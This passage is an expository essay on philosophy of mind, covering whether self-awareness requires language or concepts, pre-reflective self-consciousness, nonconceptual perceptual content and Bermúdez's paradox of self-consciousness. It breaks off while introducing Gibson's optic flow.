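# Self-Awareness Without Language or Concepts, and What It Contributes to Agency

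## What self-awareness without language would be

Self-consciousness, or self-awareness, is awareness of oneself as oneself. It differs from awareness of something that merely happens to be oneself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with the story of Oedipus, who kills a man without knowing that the man is Laius. When Oedipus hears that the slayer of Laius will meet a terrible fate, he learns something about a person who is in fact Oedipus. He does not yet know that he himself will meet that fate, and he carries on as before. On the encyclopedia's account, he becomes self-conscious in this matter only when he discovers whom he killed. He could then say "I will meet a terrible fate". Philosophers call the content of such a thought first-person or *de se* content.

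Many philosophers hold that any creature that perceives or acts is already implicitly aware of itself, before it has any thought with "I" in it. If they are right, infants and animals may have some self-awareness too. But self-awareness requires more than being aware of something that happens to be oneself. A kitten that pounces on its own tail sees part of itself, but the pouncing suggests that it doesn't see the tail as its own.

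Seeing a cup, wanting it and reaching for it are intentional states, which means that they are mental states directed at something. A mental state can also be directed at another mental state. When a doctor asks a patient to describe the pain in her foot, the patient turns her attention to the pain and thinks about it, which is reflective self-consciousness. Pre-reflective self-consciousness is the implicit awareness of the pain that she supposedly had before the doctor asked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, phenomenologists (philosophers such as Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre who begin by describing experience) agree almost unanimously that all experience involves pre-reflective self-consciousness. They add that reflection depends on it, since nobody would turn her attention to a pain she wasn't aware of at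 all. A sceptic can grant that the foot hurt all along and still doubt that the patient was aware of the pain before the doctor asked.

### Concepts, and judgements that cannot be about the wrong person

What a creature without language could be aware of depends partly on what its mental states can represent. As Kelly explains in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that beliefs and judgements need concepts but perceptual experience does not. Conceptual content is built from concepts that the thinker can recombine freely in other thoughts. Under Evans's Generality Constraint, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". For example, a person who can think that a banana is green and that a sofa is soft can also think that the banana is soft and the sofa green.

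Suppose a monkey takes yellow bananas and leaves green ones, but colour makes no difference to anything else it does or could learn to do. By Evans's test, the monkey lacks the concept of green. But it still sees each banana's colour, and this guides its hand. Its perception therefore has nonconceptual content, which is content a mental state can have even if its subject lacks the concepts needed to describe that content.

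Philosophers have not settled how much recombination the test demands. Evans conceded that the constraint is an ideal which human thought only approximates, and he exempted combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is prime". Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that if a thinker must manage every remaining combination, ordinary adults may fail, and that if the demands are weak enough, the constraint becomes trivial. This matters because some philosophers, including Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp, use the constraint to decide whether a creature has conceptual thought at all. Writing alone, Duhau doubts that any plausible reading of it nontrivially separates concept-using states from perceptions. The constraint is probably safer for measuring how freely a creature can reuse what it represents than for dividing minds into two kinds. It also does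 not mention language, so showing that an infant has no words does not settle whether the infant has concepts.

Some judgements about oneself are also immune to error through misidentification, meaning that the person judging cannot be right that someone has a property but wrong about who. Ismael, in *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media*, quotes an illustration from Ludwig Wittgenstein. After an accident, a man feels a pain in his arm, sees a broken arm at his side and takes it for his own, when it is his neighbour's. He is right that someone's arm is broken but wrong about whose. He cannot make this kind of mistake when he judges "I am in pain". On Sydney Shoemaker's definition, which *Self-Identification and Self-Reference* quotes, a speaker makes the error when he knows that some particular thing is F but wrongly judges that *a* is F, only because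 he mistakes that thing for *a*. Shoemaker credited Wittgenstein with the idea of immunity, though Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that Wittgenstein held no such thesis. The immunity covers only who has the property, so a woman who judges that she is hungry can still be wrong because she is really thirsty.

People feel only their own pains, so a judgement based on feeling a pain cannot be about someone else's. Phenomenologists trace this immunity to error to pre-reflective self-consciousness, but the simpler explanation does not require that feeling a pain include an awareness of oneself. A car's fuel gauge shows only the level in that car's tank, because a mechanic connected it to that tank, and the gauge has no awareness. It carries information that in fact concerns the car. In a mind, the equivalent is called self-related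 information. Self-representation also requires that some component of the state's content stand for the subject.

### Three claims about implicit self-awareness

Discussions of implicit self-awareness often run together three claims:

- (a) Every conscious experience includes awareness of that experience.
- (b) Every conscious experience includes awareness of its subject.
- (c) Every perception that guides action uses information about the perceiver, whether or not the perceiver is conscious of it.

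Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, argues that (a) does not entail (b). She starts from for-me-ness, the way an experience is given only to the person who has it. She treats this as a relation of awareness, R₁(s, x), between a subject s and her experience x. Awareness of oneself has a different form, R₂(s, s). In R₁, the subject is aware of x but need not be aware of herself. We don't conclude that someone is aware of herself just because she sees a table, and Guillot finds no reason in the mere notion of for-me-ness to treat experiences differently from tables.

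The gap closes if the self is just the first-personal givenness of experience, as Dan Zahavi holds, but that is a substantial claim about what selves are and needs its own defence. Guillot also allows for (b) without (a). A pianist might be aware of the tune, her fingers and her breathing throughout, without ever also being aware of her experience of playing.

Claim (c) is about the information perception must supply for an action to succeed. The psychologist James Gibson made a broad version of it central to his theory of vision, which holds that information about the perceiver always accompanies information about the surroundings. Catching a ball shows how (c) can be true while (a) and (b) are still disputed.

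Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2009), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, describe how the angle of a person's gaze above the horizontal, α, changes as she watches a ball coming straight at her. If the ball is going to drop in front of her, α rises and then falls. If it is going to pass overhead, α rises faster and faster towards the end. If it is going to hit her in the eye, α rises the whole way, but at a decreasing rate.

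The last pattern follows from simple mechanics. Suppose there is no air resistance, and the ball leaves at eye level with horizontal speed u and reaches the catcher after time T. At time t its height above her eye is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from her is u(T − t). Dividing the height by the distance gives tan α = gt/2u, which grows at a constant rate. People trying to catch the ball run in a way that produces this pattern. A catcher running forward speeds up if α begins to fall, and slows down if its rise begins to accelerate. Because the angle depends on where she stands and how she moves, the information she uses to guide her run is partly about her.

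Hardly anyone knows that they use the angle of their gaze to decide which way to run for a ball. Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who rated themselves above average at ball games how they would know which way to run. The only one who mentioned the angle of gaze was a physics graduate student, who was working it out from first principles and had the theory wrong. The researchers then explained the angle to 24 students and asked how it would change on five imagined flights. Accuracy was as high as 98% for the other flights but fell to 28% for the ball caught at eye level, and the students were no less confident about it.

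Finally, nine people caught real balls while attending to their own gaze, and immediately afterwards chose one of seven descriptions of how it had moved. For the catch nearest to eye level, the video showed α rising throughout. One person chose the right description, six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment. The sample is small, and "up then constant" is close to the right description of a rise that was slowing down. Reed and colleagues reply that people in earlier work controlled the same change at steeper angles, so people can evidently detect it.

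Even if the catchers registered the change only unconsciously, as the researchers believe, the result neither supports nor undermines (a) or (b). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who jumps for a ball knows that she is jumping and has an immediate sense of her body doing it, though not of the angle at which her leg bends. Both a defender and an opponent of (a) can accept all of the study's data, the defender saying that the catcher was aware of seeing the ball and the opponent that she was aware only of the ball. A phenomenologist might add that the catchers did experience their gaze rising but misdescribed the experience when they reflected on it.

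The evidence for the rule covers only balls that come directly at the catcher. Researchers have proposed rival rules for other flights. *The predictive outfielder* describes these rules and criticizes them for leaving out prediction of where the ball will be. Under one rule, the catcher keeps the ball's image moving along a straight line on the retina; under another, she keeps the ball's bearing constant. Both rules use quantities measured from the catcher's own position, so (c) is compatible with either. One skill cannot establish a claim about every perception that guides action. The more general reason to believe (c) is that to reach for a cup, one needs its direction and distance from oneself.

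### The view that self-consciousness needs "I"

On an older view, none of this amounts to self-consciousness. Lynne Rudder Baker, and similarly E. J. Lowe, hold that self-consciousness requires a first-person concept, which means being able to conceive of oneself as oneself and to refer to oneself with "I". On this view, children become self-conscious at some point as they acquire language, and animals that never acquire the concept never become self-conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Carruthers, Daniel Dennett and Kathleen Wilkes among the philosophers who have accordingly denied that young children are self-conscious.

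That ruling about a word has troubling consequences if consciousness itself requires self-consciousness. Carruthers has argued that a creature's experiences feel like something only if it can think about its own mental states. On this view, if infants and animals lack the concepts to do so, being hungry or hurt feels like nothing to them. Anyone who finds this unbelievable can deny that consciousness requires self-consciousness, and so give up (b) and perhaps (a). Alternatively, they can keep that requirement but deny that self-consciousness requires concepts, which allows for the nonconceptual forms that José Luis Bermúdez defends.

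The older view has another difficulty, which Bermúdez named the paradox of self-consciousness. "I" is an expression for referring to oneself as oneself. Oedipus can refer to himself as "the slayer of Laius" without realizing that he is the slayer. Mastering "I" therefore already requires self-consciousness, so using that mastery to explain self-consciousness is circular. One response is to look for sources of information that can only concern the subject and need no pronoun. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists bodily sensation, autobiographical memory, introspection, and perception of where one is among other things. But the fuel gauge also gives information that can only concern one car, and the car is not aware of itself. Something has to turn self-related information into self-awareness, and philosophers disagree about what that is and whether it requires concepts.

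### The kinds of evidence

Descriptions of experience bear most directly on (a) and (b), but people describe their experience by reflecting on it, and reflection may add the self-awareness they report. Arguments about content can settle whether a state could be about oneself as oneself without concepts, but not whether any infant or animal is in such a state. Arguments about action can settle what an agent must register about itself to act, and whether it must also represent itself or self-related information is enough.

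Experiments on adults can separate the information that controls a movement from the feeling of having made it. Studies of infants can show whether any self-awareness comes before language. Studies of adults who have lost language can show whether self-awareness survives the loss, though these adults may keep what language gave them. Experiments on animals can show how flexibly a creature uses information about its own body and situation, but further argument is needed to infer experience from flexible use.

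Reports of experience without a self threaten (b) most, because (b) is a claim about every experience and a single sound case would refute it. But it is hard to tell whether an experience lacked the subject's awareness of herself or she merely remembers it that way. Robots and other artificial agents are useful for a different question, because their builders can inspect how they work. Builders can study how much apparently self-aware behaviour a system produces from information about itself, even though it may have no experience at all.

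## Is every experience also an awareness of oneself?

The universality claim, that every conscious experience includes some self-awareness, can mean either that the subject is always aware of her experience or that she is always aware of herself. Its defenders begin by describing ordinary experience, then add arguments, because a description won't persuade someone who describes the same experience differently.

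### Counting cigarettes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage from *Being and Nothingness* (1943) in which Sartre describes a man who counts the cigarettes in a case and finds that there are twelve. The number strikes the man as a fact about the cigarettes, and he isn't thinking about himself or his counting. But if someone asks what he is doing, he replies at once, "I am counting". Sartre concludes that the man was conscious of counting all along. He calls this consciousness non-thetic, meaning that the counting was not its object.

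Sartre uses the case to argue that reflection depends on an awareness that was already there. Later in the passage, which *Sartre's Interpretation of the Cartesian Cogito* reproduces, he adds that the man's answer also covers the earlier moments of counting, when he was not reflecting. Sartre does not use the case to show that the man was aware of a self. In *The Transcendence of the Ego*, he describes running after a streetcar and finds consciousness of the streetcar but no "I". The cigarette example therefore supports (a) at most.

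Zahavi uses the same argument about someone interrupted by a question while reading a story. Schear (2009), in *Experience and self-consciousness*, calls it the interview argument and rejects it. Suppose the question is whether the world is more than five minutes old. The reader says "Of course it is" just as quickly, but nobody would infer that she had been experiencing the world's age in the background as she read. Schear compares the mistake to believing that a refrigerator's light is always on because it is on whenever you open the door.

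The comparison with the age of the world isn't exact, because the reader has believed for years that the world is old but began reading only an hour ago. Her answer therefore needs a more recent source, though that source need not be an awareness of her experience. The man with the cigarettes can answer "I am counting" because he knows that he intends to find out how many there are and that he has just reached seven. Counting is also something he does on purpose, whereas (a) covers every itch and every distant siren. Someone who notices a siren may have no idea how long she has been hearing it.

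Schear's own explanation is that a person who can think first-person thoughts is nearly always in a position to know what she is experiencing. She becomes conscious of her experience as hers only when the question prompts her to use this ability. He admits that he sometimes finds the interview argument convincing, as do a fair number of the people he has asked. He suspects this is because the reader already knew, in the everyday sense, that she was reading. But knowing that one is reading is not the same as experiencing oneself reading. The ready answer is compatible with an earlier awareness, but it establishes only that the reader could find out at once what she was experiencing.

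Schear also contrasts an experience that seems to lack self-awareness with one that has it. A reader is at first completely absorbed in her book and is not aware of herself as a reader. Late at night, when she is tired, she still follows the story, but the words begin to tremble and some look as if she will have to reread them. She is now faintly aware of herself as a reader. Zahavi cannot accept this contrast, since on his view the absorbed reader was self-aware too.

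Gallagher (2017), in *Self-defense*, answers a related appeal to trance by doubting that anyone could report such a state without having been at least implicitly aware of being in it. But this repeats the interview argument, and the absorbed reader can report afterwards what happened in the novel without remembering any awareness of reading it. The contrast counts more heavily against (b), because the reader herself seems to be missing from her experience earlier in the evening. A defender of (a) can still say that the reader was aware of her reading but not of anyone doing it.

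### The regress argument

Virtually all the phenomenologists also use an argument against higher-order theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. On these theories a mental state is conscious because of a further mental state directed at it. Schear traces a version of the argument back to Johann Gottlieb Fichte in the late eighteenth century. It goes as follows:

1. A mental state is conscious only if its subject is aware of it.
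2. She can be aware of it only through a further mental state that has it as its object.
3. The further state can make her aware of it only if that state is conscious too.

By premises 1 and 2, the further state needs another state directed at it. By premise 3, that state must also be conscious, so it needs yet another, and so on without end. Hearing a single note would then require infinitely many mental states. Since people do hear notes, at least one premise is false.

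The phenomenologists reject premise 2, holding that the woman is aware of hearing the note simply in hearing it. David Rosenthal, who defends a higher-order theory, rejects premise 3 instead. On his view, she hears the note consciously because she also has a thought about hearing it. That thought can be unconscious, and would become conscious only if she had another thought about it, so the regress stops at two states.

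Phenomenologists concede that this stops the regress but object that it leaves consciousness unexplained. Neither the hearing nor the thought is conscious on its own, and they see no reason why directing the thought at the hearing should produce an experience. Thinking about a stone doesn't make the stone conscious. Rosenthal's defenders can reply that things often have a property because of how they relate to other things. A banknote, for example, is money only because people accept it as payment. But the way people treat banknotes fully explains why they are money, whereas phenomenologists object that having a thought about the hearing doesn't fully explain why the hearing is conscious.

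The phenomenologists also need to explain this awareness. They hold that it is intrinsic to the experience, but calling it intrinsic doesn't explain it either. Schear asks why this should be any more explanatory than saying that mineness, the sense that an experience is one's own, is intrinsic to the capacity for first-person thought. The objection that a view explains nothing is therefore no reason to prefer the phenomenologists' view to Rosenthal's.

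One can also reject premise 1, which is nearly the same claim as (a). The regress argument can help someone who already accepts (a) choose a theory of the awareness, but it gives a sceptic no reason to accept (a). Harry Frankfurt, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, offers a reason. He says that being conscious of something without being aware of this consciousness would be an unconscious experience. But a woman who hears a siren without being aware of her hearing is still conscious of the siren. Frankfurt's claim follows only if being conscious of a thing already involves being aware of that consciousness, which is the point in dispute.

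Schear draws a different lesson from a related regress of Shoemaker's. Suppose that to judge "I see a canary", a man had to find someone who sees a canary and then identify that person as himself. He would have to recognize the person by something he already knew about himself, perhaps that he is wearing a red scarf. If he knew about the scarf by identifying its wearer as himself, he would need another fact to identify the wearer, and so on. At some point he must know something about himself without identifying anyone as himself.

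Shoemaker concluded that not all first-person judgements rest on identification, but he did not posit a more basic kind of self-consciousness to explain them. Schear recommends the same response to Zahavi's regress. In his view, the regress shows only that reflection doesn't have to bridge a gap between a person and her experiences, so pre-reflective awareness is unnecessary.

### What kind of awareness it would be

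Philosophers who accept a close link between consciousness and self-awareness disagree mainly about what that self-awareness consists in. The table uses the example of a woman listening to a melody to show what makes her hearing conscious on each view, and what each view implies for a creature without concepts.

| Philosopher | The woman's awareness of her hearing | A creature without concepts |
|---|---|---|
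| Franz Brentano | Her hearing has two objects, the melody and the hearing itself | Has the awareness, if a mental act can be directed at itself without concepts |
| Husserl, Sartre, Zahavi | Her hearing is aware of itself, but not as an object | Has the awareness whenever it has any experience |
| Uriah Kriegel | A single state represents both the melody and her hearing of it | Has the awareness, if a state can represent itself without concepts |
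| Rosenthal | A second state, which may be unconscious, is directed at her hearing | May have conscious experiences, depending on how rich the concepts in the second state must be |
| Carruthers | She is able to think about her own hearing | Has no experiences that feel like anything |

Brentano and the phenomenologists agree that the woman needs only one mental act, but they disagree about whether her hearing is an object of that act. For Brentano, the melody is the primary object and the hearing is the secondary one. Husserl replied that she lives through her hearing and does not observe it. Zahavi develops the point by arguing that an object of experience stands apart from the person who experiences it, as the melody does. Her hearing becomes an object only when she reflects on it.

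Kriegel has revived Brentano's account. He thinks an awareness that has no object is so mysterious that philosophers should appeal to it only as a last resort. But he also grants that an experience is related to itself much more intimately than a representation usually is to what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that, given this concession, his view may differ little from the phenomenologists'. If so, their view is also closer to Brentano's than they claim.

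Kriegel faces another difficulty, which has the same form as the story of Oedipus. Suppose someone writes in a notebook, "The longest sentence in this notebook is in English", and that sentence happens to be the longest. It is then about itself, but a reader could understand it without realizing this. If an experience represented itself only in that way, its subject would not be aware of it as her own present experience. Kriegel therefore needs to explain what kind of self-representation amounts to self-consciousness. Barbieri (2025), in *What Is Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness an Awareness Of?*, finds this type of objection particularly compelling but does not endorse the conclusion that the awareness represents nothing.

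None of the consequences in the table comes from observing infants or animals. The phenomenologists' view implies that a newborn who feels hunger is self-aware, but to conclude that newborns are self-aware, we would first have to know that they feel hunger. The view also gives little reason to expect this kind of self-awareness to contribute much to agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes pre-reflective self-consciousness as necessary but not sufficient for ascribing experiences to oneself, and adds that many animals have it but lack what else self-ascription requires.

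### Whether the awareness adds anything to the experience

Alweiss (2022) objects that Zahavi finds two phenomena where there is only one. Before a woman reflects on her experience of a portrait, that experience is transparent, meaning that it presents the portrait to her but not itself. The experience is related to her because she is the one having it, but it does not follow that she also has a sense of what it is like for her to have it.

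A phenomenologist might reply that tasting chocolate differs from imagining the taste, although both are directed at the same thing. The phenomenologist would conclude that the difference lies in the experience, and that the person tasting is aware of it. Alweiss can answer that the chocolate itself appears differently, as present in one case and absent in the other. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia is harder for her to answer. Jumping to catch a ball feels different from sitting and imagining the jump, partly because the person is actually jumping. But this example most clearly shows awareness of a moving body, which is not the same as awareness of an experience.

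Alweiss also denies that Husserl shared Zahavi's view. In her view, Husserl held that people are self-conscious, but not that they must have a sense of being a self that owns its experiences. In a later paper, Alweiss (2024) reads Husserl as agreeing with Immanuel Kant that experience must belong to someone, and that "I think" must be able to accompany all of one's presentations. Because Kant's phrase describes what a thinker must be able to do, it fits Schear's appeal to a capacity at least as well as it fits Zahavi's claim that self-awareness occurs in every experience.

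Barry Dainton and Bermúdez object to the idea of a special feeling that one's experiences or one's body are one's own. In a passage Gallagher quotes, Dainton notes that a pain normally occurs against a background of sights, sounds, bodily sensations, memories and stray thoughts. This background changes constantly, but it is stable enough to make up the familiar feeling of being oneself. If we subtracted all these experiences, no quality of mineness would remain. Dainton infers that these experiences together produce our sense of self.

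Bermúdez makes a similar point about the body. People feel where their limbs are and how they are moving, and they judge that the limbs are theirs, but in his view there is "no additional feeling of ownership". Elsewhere he defends the idea that self-awareness can exist without concepts, and he denies only that it involves this extra feeling.

Guillot objects that philosophers use "for-me-ness" to mean awareness of an experience, awareness of oneself, and also mineness, the awareness that the experience is one's own. Showing that someone is aware of an experience therefore doesn't show that they are aware of it as their own. She thinks that normal experience includes all three, but that mineness is missing in some psychiatric conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Guillot, Dainton, Robert Howell and Brad Thompson among critics who ask whether self-awareness belongs to every experience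 or only to a narrower group, such as those of normal adults.

Gallagher answers that phenomenologists only ever made the deflationary claim that mineness is part of how any experience is present to the person having it, not an extra quality added to pain or thought. On this view, Dainton's subtraction removes mineness along with the experiences. Gallagher accepts that Guillot's three concepts are distinct but doubts that we experience three separate things. He thinks we experience mineness and arrive at the other two by abstracting from it when we reflect.

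The claim still conflicts with Rosenthal's view that an experience owes its consciousness to a second mental state. It also leaves a disagreement with Bermúdez. Gallagher holds that the feeling in one's stomach as a lift goes down includes an implicit sense that this is happening to oneself, before any judgement. On Gallagher's reading, Bermúdez allows an experience of ownership only once someone has reflected and judged that the body is hers.

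Little disagreement with Dainton remains, and Gallagher himself concludes that the two of them agree. If the self-awareness in a pain is only the pain's being present to whoever has it, then (a) amounts to little more than the claim that the pain is conscious, which no one in this dispute denies. It cannot explain how the man with the cigarettes answers so quickly, since the critics also think he was conscious while he counted. It also implies nothing about an infant beyond the fact that the infant has experiences.

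The Stanford Encyclopedia also argues that without for-me-ness, a person would either have no access to her own mind or know it only in the way she knows other people's. But Schear's account avoids both outcomes, because a woman who can say straight away that her foot hurts knows her pain in a way nobody else does, even if she wasn't aware of it as hers until someone asked.

The thin reading makes exceptions hard to find, as the encyclopedia points out. Even the states that people report under drugs, in meditation or during psychiatric illness are present to someone. Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, accordingly defends a subjective dimension in drug-induced ego dissolution. Gallagher, by contrast, remarks that if the sense of ownership does go missing in pathological cases, it is not essential to experience, though it is still present in everyday life. The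 claim would then hold for ordinary experience but not for all experience.

### Awareness of the experience, or of the person having it

Barbieri assumes (a) and argues that (b) follows. Barbieri thinks "I am in this mental state" expresses the awareness in an experience more accurately than "This mental state is occurring." On the opposing view, this awareness is anonymous and the second sentence expresses it best. Barbieri's own introspection supports the first, but an opponent can report otherwise, and infants and animals might differ from adults. Barbieri therefore argues from what mental states are.

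Rosenthal had already claimed that nobody can be aware of a particular mental state without being aware of whose it is. Kriegel replied that this might hold for thoughts about a state but need not hold for something closer to perceiving it. To support Rosenthal's claim, Barbieri borrows a distinction from Michael Thau. A tomato's being red is nothing more than the tomato's having that colour. A state of the brain, by contrast, is something like a part of the brain, or the condition of a part. If mental states resemble the tomato's redness, then a woman's seeing the blue sky consists of the woman, the property of seeing a blue sky, and a time. The argument is then:

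1. In pre-reflective self-consciousness, a subject is aware of a particular mental state of hers.
2. That state consists in her having a mental property at a certain time.
3. Nobody can be directly aware of such a state without being aware of what makes it up.
4. She is therefore aware of herself.

Barbieri defends premise 2 by arguing that people are conscious, and that their mental states are conscious only in a derivative sense. If mental states were like parts of a person, we would have to explain her consciousness by the consciousness of something inside her. Barbieri admits that this supports the premise only indirectly.

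Howell has raised an objection that bears on premise 3. Someone who hears the meow of Merlin the cat may not be aware of Merlin in any interesting sense. Likewise, a person could be aware of an experience that belongs to her without being aware of herself. Barbieri replies that an experience is more like a fact, not a property like a meow, and that a fact is nothing more than its constituents. Howell also observes that one can perceive the sun's rising before the sun appears, by noticing the brightening sky. Barbieri answers that this requires an inference from effect to cause, whereas pre-reflective awareness is direct.

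Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that the woman is aware of herself *as herself*. A kitten watching its own tail twitch sees, without inference, a fact that has its tail as a constituent, yet it pounces on the tail as if it belonged to something else. Similarly, the time is as much a constituent of the woman's seeing as she is, but she can look at the sky at ten past four without any idea that it is ten past four. Barbieri could say that the woman is aware of the time as now and of the subject as herself, but the "as herself" would need a separate argument, because premises 1 to 3 don't provide one.

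Millière (2019), in *Self in Mind*, rejects any version of the universality claim strong enough to be controversial. He finds the weak readings of both (a) and (b) plausible and even illuminating, but would prefer to state them without the word "self-consciousness". He considers the strong readings, on which every experience has some further feature, inadequately supported. He instead defends the typicalist claim that ordinary experiences usually involve consciousness of oneself as oneself, although experience could exist without it.

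Millière describes three ways in which people are conscious of themselves. They think about themselves. They feel sensations in parts of their bodies, and are ordinarily conscious of themselves as the body's owner when they do. They also perceive things from a particular place, and are ordinarily conscious of themselves as located there. He considers the last the most pervasive.

A single experience without any sense of self would refute (b) but not the typicalist claim. The typicalist claim is about what ordinary experience happens to be like, so it could hold for adults without holding for infants or animals. It could be true of them even if they lack language, since in Millière's view neither bodily nor spatial self-consciousness requires concepts. He still has to show that someone who sees a cup to her left is conscious of herself as the one it is to the left of, and does not merely see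 it as being to the left.

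## Representing the world and oneself without concepts

Seeing a cup to her left may or may not make a person aware of herself, depending on what her experience represents. For a creature without language, the answer also depends on what an experience can represent without concepts. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether perception has nonconceptual content. Those who think it does disagree about whether this content ever includes the perceiver.

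### Seeing a colour without having a concept of it

Most people can tell two similar shades of red apart when they see them side by side, though the only concept they have for either is "red". Evans asked whether we really have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. If we don't, our experience represents differences we have no concepts for, so some of its content is nonconceptual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), this argument from fineness of grain has caused more discussion than the other arguments about perceptual experience.

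John McDowell replies that a perceiver does have a concept for each shade she sees, because she can look at a sample and think "that shade". Kelly and others object that having a concept means being able to use it again. A shopper might look at a paint sample, put it down, and a minute later be unable to tell it from the one next to it on the rack, in which case she saw the exact shade but kept no concept of it. McDowell accepts that the concept must outlast the sample, though Bill Brewer, who shares his view of perception, has suggested revising this requirement.

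Another objection is that the shopper can think "that shade" only because she sees it, so seeing the shade must come before having the concept. Brewer answers that seeing the shade is having an experience whose content includes the concept "that shade", so neither has to come first. But even if McDowell is right that adults can form a concept for every shade they see, it doesn't follow that they need the concept to see the shade. McDowell's reply weakens one argument for nonconceptual content, but it doesn't show that perception is conceptual.

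A second argument comes from how children learn concepts. A child presumably acquires the concept of red by seeing red things. If she couldn't see their colour without already having the concept, she could never learn the concept this way. Adina Roskies argues that anyone who denies that nonconceptual perception plays a part in this learning must accept far too many innate concepts. Giving the child the concept "that shade" instead is little help, since it seems to require the concept of a shade, which she must also have learned.

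### Infants, animals and what counts as a concept

Christopher Peacocke considers the behaviour of infants and animals the most important reason to believe in nonconceptual content. In an experiment that Renée Baillargeon published in 1987, infants a few months old watched a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest. They then saw it apparently swing through an object behind it, and their interest returned. They seem to have expected the hidden object to stop the screen. To explain this, psychologists say that the infants represented an object they could no longer see.

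The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke concludes that infants have a simple concept of an object. Others point out that infants' expectations about objects seem to concern only how they move and persist. If infants can't use the same ability in thoughts about anything else, they fail Evans's Generality Constraint, and their representations of objects are nonconceptual.

Both sides accept Baillargeon's result, but they disagree because they mean different things by "concept". If having the concept of a cup only requires being able to tell cups from other things and treat them suitably, then infants and animals have many concepts, but they have none if it requires being able to justify judgements about cups in words.

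The argument also assumes that adults see the world in much the way that infants and animals do. McDowell denies this because he thinks acquiring concepts transforms perception itself, rather than adding concepts to the experience an infant already has. His main reason is that seeing a tree justifies an adult in believing that there is a tree, and he thinks only something with conceptual content can justify a belief. Peacocke replies that part of having the concept of a square is being ready to apply it to things that look a certain way. So the way a thing looks can be a reason to judge that it is square, even if the look is nonconceptual.

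McDowell's view of justification concerns adults, who have beliefs to justify. Even if he is right about adults, infants and animals might perceive without concepts, and his argument does not show whether they could represent themselves.

### Nonconceptual states and nonconceptual contents

"Nonconceptual" can describe a mental state or its content. A state is nonconceptual if someone can be in it without having the concepts needed to describe what it represents, while a content is nonconceptual if it does not consist of concepts. The philosopher Richard Heck drew this distinction in 2000, and critics have since used it against the argument from fineness of grain. The shopper's state is nonconceptual because she can see a shade without having a concept of it, but its content might still be conceptual, since a colour expert who has the concept might believe exactly what she sees.

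Bermúdez replies that someone who accepts only nonconceptual states has to explain why believing something takes concepts when seeing it does not. The obvious explanation is that beliefs and perceptions have different kinds of content. *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* argues that philosophers should ask whether a person must use a concept to have the experience, since having the concept proves little. A colour expert might have a concept for every shade in a room and use none of them as she glances round it.

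If an infant's states are nonconceptual but their content is not, its experience could have the same content as an adult's thought "The cup is near me", although the infant doesn't understand that it is the one the cup is near. It is doubtful whether this would count as awareness of itself *as itself*.

### Could a creature without any concepts represent the world?

Everyone in the examples so far except the infants has some concepts. In 1992 Peacocke argued that a creature with none could not have nonconceptual content either, at least about places:

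1. To represent places, a creature must be able to recognize a place when it returns there.
2. To do this, it must keep track of its own changing position.
3. To keep track of its own position, it needs at least a rudimentary concept of itself.

Suppose a rat drinks from a pond on its left, wanders off and comes back from the other side, so that the pond is now on its right. Unless the rat takes account of its own movement, it will mistake the pond for a second one. Bermúdez accepts that representing places and representing one's own position depend on each other, but he thinks the rat can represent its position without concepts, including a concept of itself.

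According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke had changed his mind by 2002 and come to think that these abilities require no concept of oneself and no first-person notion of any kind. The second claim creates a problem for anyone who wants to find self-awareness in animals. If the rat can find its way back to the pond without any first-person notion, its success does not show that it represents itself.

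### The circle in explaining "I"

Bermúdez thinks some nonconceptual content must be first-person because he sees no other way out of the paradox of self-consciousness. Spelled out step by step, the circle is:

1. A person can think "I"-thoughts because she has mastered the word "I".
2. She has mastered the word because she understands that each use of it refers to whoever produced it.
3. To apply this rule to her own speech, she must know that she herself produced the word.
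4. "I produced that word" is itself an "I"-thought.

De Sá Pereira, in *Metaphysical Self-identity without Epistemic Self-identification*, shows with an example why the third step is necessary. Ernst is in pain and phones his mother, who is out, so he leaves a message saying "I feel pain". Later the pain stops and he forgets about it. When he comes home and plays the message, he doesn't recognize the voice. He understands the rule for "I" and concludes that whoever left the message was in pain, but not that he himself was. "Whoever left the message" picks out Ernst without his knowing it, as "the slayer of Laius" picks out Oedipus.

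A child learning to talk faces the same difficulty if she has no way of representing herself until she has mastered "I". Bermúdez proposes that she already has nonconceptual first-person content. She can then register that a word came from her, and use this to learn what "I" refers to.

Bermúdez thinks this content must be nonconceptual because he holds that creatures without language have no concepts. In his view, having a concept requires being able to give reasons for at least some of the inferences one makes with it, which takes language. Meeks (2001), in *How Primitive is Self-Consciousness?*, considers this too strict. Meeks cites experiments by Susan Carey in which four-year-olds judged that a worm was more likely than a toy mechanical monkey to have a spleen. The children probably couldn't have identified their reasons as reasons, yet Bermúdez credits them with the concept of a living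 animal. Bermúdez could answer that these children can talk and can give reasons for some of their other inferences.

De Sá Pereira agrees that the child must represent herself before she can talk, but asks why she couldn't do so with a concept that requires no language. Such a concept would break the circle just as well. The paradox is therefore a reason to look for self-representation before language, but not to expect it to be nonconceptual.

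### How the perceiver's own movement affects what she sees

Bermúdez looks for this first-person content in what philosophers call self-specifying information, the information about the perceiver that Gibson found in all perception. Gibson's best-known example is optic flow, the way the whole scene streams past a moving observer.

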